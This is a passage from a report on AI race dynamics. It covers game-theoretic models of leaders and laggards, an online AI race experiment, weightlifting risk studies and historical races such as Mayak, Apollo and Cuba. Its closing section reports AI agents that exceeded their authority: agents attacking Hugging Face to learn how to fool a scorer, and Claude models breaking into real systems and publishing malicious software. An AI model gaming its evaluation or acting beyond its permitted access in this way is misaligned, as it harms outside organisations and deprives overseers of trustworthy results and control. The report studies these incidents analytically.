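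That last point explains much of the disagreement with the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a trailing state can be the main source of danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins and, like Roussel and colleagues, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. They also let a team of any capability make its AI perfectly safe by going more slowly, which the trailing state in Stafford and colleagues' model cannot do. Finally, their teams choose only once, so none of them can wait and catch up.

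Which assumptions fit better depends on how the trailing state would use its AI. If it hopes to overtake the leader and build the decisive system first, Armstrong and colleagues' model is a reasonable guide, and a wide gap is reassuring. If it deploys weaker systems while still behind, the model cannot represent the danger. The model also doesn't account for people who react badly to losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' position in a race to unsafe choices, although in that experiment the risk fell only on the player who took it.

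The formula Δ/e also implies that a leader can increase safety by making defeat less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every firm values those causes as highly as its own profits, effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A leader with a gap of 0.3 can then choose complete safety. Sharing profits would probably lower enmity much less for a government that fears domination more than lost income.

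### Rivals that give up

A state that is far enough behind may stop competing. Economists have studied this "discouragement" of laggards in patent races, where the first firm to make an invention collects most of the reward. A firm with a 2 percent chance of winning a $1 billion prize has an expected gain of $20 million, so it will not spend $50 million on the attempt. The leader can discourage the laggard further by speeding up whenever the laggard gets close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites work from the 1980s that found such discouragement in races where firms watch and respond to each other's progress.

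Stafford and Trager (2022) apply the idea to states in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, a state can pay to do AI research in each period. A discovery brings immediate benefits and may be the breakthrough to "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period. Research also sometimes causes a failure that harms both states.

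A state far behind has almost no chance of making the breakthrough, so once the gap is wide enough, it stops doing research unless ordinary discoveries alone are worth the cost. If they are worth somewhat more than the cost, it may still agree to stop in return for older discoveries from the leader. The leader can have good reason to offer this deal even to a distant rival, because it would suffer from the rival's failures too. Stafford and Trager call these results the "Hopeless Laggard effect".

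When ordinary discoveries are even more valuable, neither state will accept the deal at every gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses because it might still win. When the gap is two discoveries, both states accept. When it is three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect" because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. High stakes are one of the conditions for the effect, since a leader with a lot to lose has more reason to bargain with a rival that could overtake it.

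To persuade the laggard to stop racing, the leader has to share technology rather than offer money. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse to stop. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager compare this arrangement to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states renounce nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

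A distant laggard drops out unprompted only if it gains little from ordinary discoveries, an assumption that fits AI unusually badly. Stafford and Trager themselves write that near-term AI research brings immediate benefits in fields from defence to marking homework. A state can want those benefits even if it has no hope of leading. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving human-level AI has negative expected value for them.

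A takeoff could also prevent the bargain. Negotiations between governments are slow, and if the capability gap widens quickly, two states may have little time to negotiate while both would still accept a deal. Giving up the race to build the most capable AI also does not commit a state to being careful with the AI it already has. It could still put existing systems in charge of its air defences.

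### Pausing from behind

The most hopeful argument is that a trailing state could visibly stop first, which would remove the leader's reason to hurry. If the trailing state is going to lose anyway, it would rather lose to a leader that has taken time to make its AI safe.

The condition for this to pay is easy to derive. Suppose that if the trailing state races, it has a chance p of winning safely, and the total chance of disaster is r. Racing is then worth −r − (1 − r − p)e. If it pauses instead, it gives up its chance of winning but the chance of disaster falls by x. Pausing is therefore worth −(r − x) − (1 − r + x)e. Subtracting the value of racing from this leaves x(1 − e) − pe, so pausing is better when

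x/p > e/(1 − e).

The right-hand side is the same as in the rule for the single gamble because the state faces the same trade in reverse, giving up some chance of victory for a lower chance of disaster. The table gives the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster, in percentage points, that would make a pause worthwhile.

| Enmity | 1% chance of winning | 5% chance of winning | 20% chance of winning |
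| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 45 | Impossible |

Holding back also removes the risk from the state's own AI. If that AI would have added 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, then at an enmity of 0.6 and a 5 percent chance of winning, the leader only has to cut its own risk by another 2.5 points to make holding back worthwhile for the state.

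The argument for holding back is strongest when the trailing state has no realistic chance of winning, prefers the leader's victory to an AI takeover and would gain little from finishing second. The leader must also be able to see that its rival has stopped, and be confident that it can use some of its lead to work on safety and still win.

All of these conditions are doubtful. Research is unpredictable, so a state a few months behind may get lucky, and the table shows that even a small chance of winning sharply increases the reduction in risk needed for it to accept a pause. If the state hates the leader enough, with an enmity of 1 or more, no reduction is enough.

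Second place may also be worth something. In a slow takeoff, or one in which defence is easier than attack, a state with a second-rate AI might be able to protect itself. Suppose that having such a system reduces the loss in a defeat from 0.6 to 0.55. If the total risk of disaster is 20 percent and the chance of winning is 5 percent, the leader's pause now has to cut the risk by about 17 percentage points, instead of 7.5, for holding back to be worthwhile. This small benefit has a large effect because the state would get it in most of the futures in which it races.

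The biggest doubt is whether the leader would use the extra time to pause. If there is only a one-in-three chance that it would, a pause must cut the risk by 22.5 percentage points to reduce it by 7.5 on average, which is impossible if the total risk is only 20 percent. A leader that paused might also discover that the danger was greater than it had thought, and extend the pause. But one proponent of pausing from behind has since largely given up the argument, because a takeoff may be too abrupt for such a pause to work and a short pause would not come close to making AI safe.

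Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much one actor's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe. Three identical companies go through an 18-month takeoff that ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario and does not offer as an estimate. Each company puts half its computing power into making AI more capable. If one company cuts this share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three cut their share almost to zero, it falls to 6 percent.

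Gan's formulas imply that about 14 of the 18 points gained by one company's restraint come from the danger it no longer creates, and only about 4 come from its rivals slowing down. The rivals have little reason to slow down more, because each company bears only part of the danger it creates but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. In this calibration, a small slowdown by one company has no effect on the others. If the prize for winning were smaller relative to what the losers keep, the others would respond by speeding up.

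The restrained company's chance of winning without a catastrophe falls from about 8 percent to below 1 percent, so x/p in the condition for pausing is about 2.3. Restraint is then the better choice if enmity is below about 0.7. In Gan's calibration, a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75, so the company slightly prefers to race. A company that was already behind would have less chance of winning to give up, so restraint might be the better choice for it. Gan's model cannot be used to check this because all its companies start level.

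### When the leader should wait instead

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes almost the opposite assumptions. Two firms choose at each moment how fast to develop AI, from zero to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how far the leader is ahead of safety research.

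In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm always races. If the leader has not gone too far beyond what is safe, it slows down or stops until the trailing firm catches up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. A trailing firm that paused would do harm in this equilibrium, because the leader would have to wait longer and so would find waiting less attractive.

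The trailing firm can race safely in this model because only the most capable AI is dangerous, and neither firm can be more careless than the other at the same level of capability. This supports letting a rival catch up if it does so without dropping precautions, but the trailing state in the takeoff argument might drop them to catch up.

Whether pacing is possible depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Compared with pacing, racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If the danger is below that amount, pacing forever is not an equilibrium of this kind. A firm whose rival races regardless loses more profit growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down too. If the danger is above (1 − g)α, pacing forever is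 still an equilibrium but racing forever is not.

Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can get there by slowing down alone. In one illustration, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing too. A trailing state that hopes to calm the leader faces a similar difficulty, because the leader's response depends on what it expects to happen next.

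Secrecy makes cooperation even harder. If firms can develop AI internally before anyone else sees it, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the intermediate range of danger, provided the risk is never too high, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh also point to work by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) on how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. More information reduces risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it increases risk. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can't use the information to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain.

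Even a visible stop may not be enough if nobody wants to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until one of them stops for good. When the danger is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop before the danger outweighs the gains from going further. If news travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If news travels somewhat faster, each firm waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

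If each firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster, even when neither is a fanatic. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each side loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. An early stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. A trailing state can avoid part of this problem by pausing first, without conditions. It will do so only if the pause is worthwhile even when the leader carries on, or if it is fairly sure that the leader will stop too.

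### Learning from the leader and fearing one's own AI

A trailing state has one clear advantage: it can learn from the leader's mistakes. Stafford and Trager assume that technology the leader shares carries no risk of failure for the recipient, because the leader has already tested it. A state a few months behind might also copy the leader's methods for testing and supervising AI, and catch up without taking the same risks.

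Copying from the leader helps a state that wants to be careful, but it can also lead a state to deploy when it would otherwise have held back. The state in the earlier single-gamble example would accept at most a 15 percent risk of disaster. It would not deploy a system with a 20 percent risk. If copying halved that risk, it would deploy, and the chance that it causes a disaster would rise from zero to 10 percent. Copying makes everyone safer only if the reduction in risk outweighs the state's greater willingness to deploy.

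The leader may also have little to share that would help its rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make cooperation on safety research harder and encourage secrecy. Safety methods that do leak may not suit a system with a different design, and in a takeoff the leader's newest methods may depend on AI that its rival does not have. If the leader's first serious mistake is a disaster for the whole world, the lesson will come too late for anyone to use.

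In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Delayed or partial publication would bring back some of the racing. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so it does not show whether a state could safely publish discoveries that a hostile government would use.

Rulers who care above all about staying in power have a different reason for caution. An AI they cannot control threatens their position as directly as a foreign enemy does. Chinese officials' remarks about keeping AI under human control may partly reflect this worry. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, enmity falls as the ruler's valuation of a catastrophe becomes more negative. Suppose a ruler values a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 0. If the ruler values a catastrophe at −1, enmity is 0.5, and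 the ruler will race whether level with the leader or far behind. If the value is −5, enmity is about 0.17. The model's formulas then imply that the ruler will pause even when hopelessly behind, provided the leader pauses too and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

Whether fear of AI holds a ruler back depends on how it compares with their fear of defeat. If they expect to lose power after a defeat, enmity stays high and the fear of AI restrains them very little. That fear may also apply only to certain uses. A ruler might refuse to let AI command the palace guard or the missile forces but let it run a research laboratory with hardly any supervision, because the threat to their own position is harder to see there.

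## Evidence from experiments and earlier technology races

In race models, a trailing actor can be reckless or cautious, depending on the assumptions about its chances of winning and about who suffers when something goes wrong. Experiments and history offer some evidence on which assumptions fit real people and governments. The main prediction to test comes from Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a laggard is dangerous when it hates to lose and still has a fair chance of winning.

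### An experimental AI race

The most direct test is an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026). Pairs of participants played companies competing in a technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average length was nine rounds. Players could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and risk.

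The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 units each. Players also earned a small amount in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe carried a risk only for players who won or tied. They could suffer a "setback" and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the player's group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

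These rules make a single Unsafe move very attractive. If both players choose Safe for all nine rounds, they tie and get 59 units each. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins outright and can expect about 99 units even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, because one Unsafe move out of nine adds only a 10 percent risk. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, the best reply depends on the maximum risk. Matching every move yields about 61 units when the maximum is 10 percent but only about 7 when it is 90 percent, hardly more than the 5.4 units a player gets by always choosing Safe and losing.

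Losing was also almost as bad as a setback. A loser typically kept between 5 and 17 units, while a winner who avoided a setback had 110 to 120. On the race models' scale, this is an enmity of roughly 0.85 to 0.95, so if players who fall behind tend to become reckless, the experiment should have shown it.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and they expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis played Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time under the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent under the 90 percent maximum.

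Participants under the 10 percent maximum played Unsafe more often, 64.0 percent of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) But the experimenters added this group after the first results had differed from what their model predicted, and it was made up of different people. About 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in Unsafe play between the groups is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits.

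### How much falling behind mattered

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han explored how choices depended on the state of the race. The claim in the title comes from this analysis, which they had not preregistered. In one full version of the regression, each extra step ahead lowers the log-odds of playing Unsafe by 0.296, with a p-value of 0.048. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if none existed, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) In the other full version, which leaves out what the player did in the first round, the drop is 0.238 and the p-value is 0.113. By the larger estimate, a player who chooses Unsafe half the time when level would do so 57 percent of the time when one step behind.

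Even this applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the first version gives a different answer for each combination of last moves:

| Last moves | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to play it again. The difference between the first and third rows has stronger statistical support (p = 0.011) than the figure in the first row. In simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of race position for all situations, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

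The rival's last move mattered more than race position. If the player's own last move was Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 84 percent (p = 0.002), so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so 65 percent of the time. For comparison, a player falls a whole step behind only after the rival has twice played Unsafe while the player played Safe. However, in the type of regression the experimenters had preregistered, neither effect reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, with p-values of 0.057 for the rival's last move and 0.064 for race position.

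Winners played Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this, because both players have the same number of rounds and whoever chooses Unsafe more often gains more steps. For the same reason, a player one step behind has played Unsafe exactly two fewer times than the rival. Cautious people therefore tend to end up behind, which could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. Consistent with this, the estimated effect of race position grows once the regression controls for the player's first move, which partly separates cautious players from bold ones. An experimenter could settle the question by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

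Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that repeat the rival's last move after opening with Safe or with Unsafe. A player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f is a strategy's expected payoff and β measures how strongly payoffs influence choices. With β = 2, the model favours constant Unsafe play under the 10 percent maximum. Under the 60 percent maximum it favours opening with Unsafe and then copying, and under the 90 percent maximum it favours opening with Safe and then copying. The version that best fits the participants has a β of only 0.01. At that value, a player offered a strategy that earns 50 units more switches to it 62 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

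None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead. The experimenters treat the two copying strategies as rough approximations of a rule that depends on the gap. But if a model without such a rule can reproduce the overall pattern, its fit is not evidence that falling behind matters.

Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their regressions show associations, although the word "drives" in the title implies a cause. The data support the narrower conclusion that people tend to answer an Unsafe move with another, and that after a round in which both played Safe, the player who is behind may be somewhat more likely to switch to Unsafe. For a trailing state, the leader's visible behaviour would then matter at least as much as the size of the gap. However, a setback in the experiment took money only from the player who had caused it, so the results cannot show whether people would be more or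 less careful with a risk to everyone.

### Weightlifters and other contestants

Contests with prizes also show who gambles, and the best evidence comes from weightlifting. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. A lifter has six attempts and must announce the weight before each one. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announced weight therefore shows how much risk the athlete chose to take, separately from how well the lift goes.

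Risk-taking rises from first place to sixth and then falls. A lifter in sixth place announces 1.8 kilograms more than one in first place, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below 17th place, lifters take no more risk than the leader. Genakos and Pagliero think risk-taking falls because catching up becomes less likely further down the ranking.

This is close to the pattern that Stafford and colleagues predict, in which the most risk comes from competitors who are behind but still in contention. It is also better evidence than the AI race experiment in two respects. The athletes were professionals competing for large rewards, and their rankings changed a great deal during a competition because many lifts fail. The average athlete's best and worst positions were more than six places apart. The same person can therefore be compared in different positions, so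 the result does not simply reflect bolder people ending up in sixth place.

A lifter was also at least 10 percent more likely to succeed at a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, probably because of the pressure of leading. Race models usually assume that a leader causes an accident only when it has chosen to accept the risk. If pressure also makes mistakes more likely, a leader with a rival close behind could be more dangerous than its chosen level of safety implies.

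A gamble helps a trailing competitor only if the leader cannot neutralise it. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) studied contests in which two people each choose a safe or a risky strategy. It found that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. Experimental subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

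A short calculation shows why the second factor matters. Suppose that gambling adds a random amount with mean zero and variance σ² to a player's score, while playing safe adds nothing. If only the trailing player gambles, the final gap has variance σ². If both gamble, it has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two gambles. The leader wants the gap to vary as little as possible, so if ρ is above ½, it should gamble when the trailing player does. At ρ = 1, both scores change by the same amount, so the leader is certain to stay ahead.

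If two AI companies bet on the same new training method, it will probably work for both or for neither. So a trailing company cannot overtake the leader by taking a risk that the leader will copy. It has to try something different, such as removing safeguards that the leader keeps.

Evidence from other contests is mixed. In experiments by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015), the choice that won one round strongly affected how much risk the other contestants took in the next. Contestants took less risk when they could not see the winner's choice or when there were fewer of them. This supports the finding that people copy risky rivals. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, describe conditions under which both leaders and trailing players should take risks, and their subjects' choices matched their model's predictions 78 percent of the time.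 But *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examines two-stage contests between professional teams and finds no support for the idea that those who are behind take more risk because they have nothing to lose.

### Earlier technology races

Past races between states had much higher stakes than experiments, but nobody can rerun them with the positions reversed. To compare them with the argument about AI, we can ask whether the state that took a risk was behind, whether it knew it was behind, whether its rivals and bystanders shared the risk, and whether the other side took similar risks.

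| Case | Behind? | Aware of its position? | Shared risk? | Similar risks on the other side? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | No | No, it feared Germany was ahead | Yes, if the atmosphere could ignite | No |
| Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, from 1948 | Yes | Yes | Mostly local | Yes |
| Soviet Moon programme, 1967–72 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soviet Perimeter system, from 1985 | In some respects | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
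| German bomb project, 1939–45 | Yes, from about 1942 | No | Hardly any risk taken | Yes |
| Eisenhower's delegation, 1950s | Ahead in nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | To some extent |

The Manhattan Project shows that a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can be enough to start a race. Its scientists feared that Germany was ahead, but the German effort was small and soon fell far behind. Stafford and colleagues present the decision to test the atomic bomb, despite the worry that it might ignite the atmosphere, as an example of a state accepting a risk partly because it feared a rival.

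However, it is a weak example of recklessness. The physicists checked the calculations and found the danger extremely unlikely. A few people could do this without delaying the bomb, so nobody had to choose between a serious risk and a serious delay. Fear of Germany cannot explain the final decision either. By late 1944, Allied investigators had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan, so those who ran it had little reason to stop just because Germany was no longer a rival.

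**Mayak.** After the United States bombed Hiroshima, the Soviet Union knew it was behind. Stalin ordered a crash programme, and a reactor at Mayak in the Urals began to make plutonium in 1948. When tubes inside the reactor corroded early the next year, managers ordered workers to remove the irradiated uranium, sort it and reload it, because the country had no other supply. The workers received very high doses of radiation. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, upstream of villages where about 28,000 people lived, and for years it did not tell them why they were falling ill.

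The Soviet bomb program is the clearest of the four cases of a trailing state trading safety for speed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. The harm fell on Soviet workers and villagers and did little damage to the United States. American managers had made similar choices at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State. In 1945 they processed fuel before its radioactive iodine had decayed, to get plutonium sooner, and the iodine drifted over nearby farms. Careless habits from the race were still causing harm long after the Soviet Union had caught up. The Soviet plant's worst accident, the explosion of a waste tank in 1957, came eight years after the first Soviet bomb.

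**The Moon programme.** By early 1967 the Soviet Union had not put anyone in space for two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. All three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had failed. Soviet officials still launched Vladimir Komarov in one that April, and he died when its parachute did not open properly. They had planned to launch three more people in a second Soyuz the next day, and cancelled only because the first was already in trouble.

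The N1, the rocket meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon, shows the same preference for speed and economy. Its designers never built a stand to fire all 30 first-stage engines together. The rocket launched four times, always without a crew, and failed each time. One failure destroyed the launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.

Two facts count against treating this as typical of a state that is behind. First, the United States took the larger risk in late 1968. Soviet officials had a chance to send people around the Moon before the Americans, but they held back after an uncrewed spacecraft crashed on its return. That December, the United States sent Apollo 8 to the Moon on only the third flight of the Saturn V rocket, even though the second flight had suffered engine failures. It did so partly because it feared the Soviets would get there first. A leader taking more risk because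 its rival is close fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues better than the one by Stafford and colleagues. Second, Apollo had also already lost three astronauts, in a fire during a ground test in January 1967.

States have often accepted heavy losses among their own people to get better technology quickly. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. Such losses are weak evidence of whether a government would take a risk that could also harm its own leaders.

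Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, resembles the takeoff argument more closely, because a mistake could have killed people all over the world. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles in Europe could destroy Moscow within minutes, before anyone could order a response, so they built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, the authority to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

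Rendall and colleagues see a precedent here for automated launch decisions, but it is at best a partial one. By these accounts, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so people still made the final decision. The system may even have made war by mistake less likely, since a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to fire at the first sign of an attack. The Soviet Union was also not clearly behind. By 1985 it had many more nuclear warheads than the United States, although it lagged in computing and feared that its command centres would not survive an attack.

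**Eisenhower's delegation.** A generation earlier, the United States had also delegated authority over nuclear weapons, when it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower allowed commanders in Europe to use them if Soviet forces invaded, in case communications with Washington failed. He knew that a subordinate might do something foolish and start a war. Because he kept the decision secret, Stafford and colleagues infer that he aimed to win a war rather than deter one.

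The case shows that a state can delegate dangerous decisions even when it is ahead. But Eisenhower may still have felt behind, because Soviet ground forces in Europe outnumbered those of the Western allies. He used the technology in which his country was strongest to make up for that weakness. A state that leads in AI can therefore have the same reasons to hand over control as one that is behind, for example if it has fewer ships or soldiers than its enemy.

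### A laggard that did not race

Germany's atomic bomb project is a counterexample. Germany had excellent physicists and began nuclear research in 1939, before the United States had a large programme. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the government never made a serious attempt to build a bomb, even when it was losing the war and desperate.

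But German leaders did not know that they were behind. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, several at first refused to believe it. A government that thinks nobody can build a weapon in time has no reason to gamble on one. So the case supports the claim that beliefs matter more than the actual gap, but it does not show how a trailing state behaves once it knows it is behind.

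Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. If Speer's memory is reliable, even the Nazi government took some notice of a risk to the whole world. But it lost interest in the bomb mainly because success seemed far away, and it spent heavily on rockets instead. Stafford and colleagues expect such shifts to be common, with states that find one race too costly usually looking for another source of advantage. They struggle to find a historical case in which research competition alone became ruinously expensive.

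### Cuba and a double-digit risk

The closest historical match to the argument may be the Cuban missile crisis, although it concerned where to put existing missiles rather than how to build new ones. In 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and a large lead in missiles that could reach the other side's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew this and secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to protect the island and partly to narrow the gap quickly. The trailing state thus endangered itself, its rival and many other countries.

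The United States then took a great risk too, by blockading Cuba. Rendall and colleagues cite this as evidence that a state might accept some danger of nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. President Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If Kennedy meant it, a head of government has already tolerated the kind of double-digit risk that Hendrycks and colleagues fear in an AI race. But the United States was ahead in the arms race, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed down when they saw how close war was. Once an AI system has escaped control, leaders may have no such chance to reconsider.

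### From players and past governments to future ones

A game with a £2 prize can show that people react to a rival's behaviour even when they have little to gain, but not how a president would weigh losing a war against a disaster for everyone. Higher stakes could make people more careful, or they could make defeat look so bad that almost any gamble seems worthwhile. Weightlifters have careers at stake, but they lose only an attempt if a lift fails.

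Governments also decide differently from individuals. They have advisers, rival ministries and time to check for dangers, as the Manhattan Project physicists did when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. But they can also hide accidents and leave other people to suffer the harm, as Soviet officials did at the Mayak nuclear plant. Experiments in which one person plays a whole company leave out both effects.

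The historical cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the states that raced. Sweden worked on an atomic bomb for years and gave it up in the 1960s, but few accounts of arms races mention it. If four states took reckless risks when they were behind, that would be alarming out of five that had ever been behind, but much less so out of forty. The Soviet government was also involved in three of the four cases of risk-taking in the original comparison, and in the missiles in Cuba. These cases may show as much about the Soviet political system, in which officials could endanger citizens without answering to them, as about the effects of being behind.

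A better test would compare leaders and laggards in the same races, but this is where the evidence is weakest. Hanford, Apollo 8, Eisenhower's delegation and the blockade of Cuba all show leaders taking comparable risks. The historical record is therefore better evidence that rivalry makes states less careful than that falling behind has a large additional effect. Only the weightlifting data clearly show an additional effect from falling behind, and it is modest.

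The Soviet Union came second in the races to the atomic bomb and to the Moon, and it remained a great power after both. In an AI takeoff, by contrast, a government might believe that second place would be permanent. No government has yet had to act on that belief about a technology it could not be sure of controlling.

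## Risky choices open to a trailing state and how each could end human control

A real trailing government would face more specific choices than the one in the race models, which is whether to deploy a dangerous system or wait. It could shorten or skip safety tests, let AI systems do AI research that nobody reviews, run stolen or copied models, give AI authority in weapons systems, cyber operations or government, or release models openly to erode the leader's advantage. Each choice would remove a different human check on AI. The danger depends partly on whether AI systems stay within the limits people set. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that some of the most capable systems had gone beyond those limits.

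### AI agents that exceeded their authority

The attack on Hugging Face is the largest of these cases. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its hacking tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

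Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

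METR's investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is unusually good access. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, the models were wrongly told that they had no internet access. They mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise.

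The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, wrongly dismissed it, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic is judging its own product, although it has published a fairly detailed account of what went wrong.

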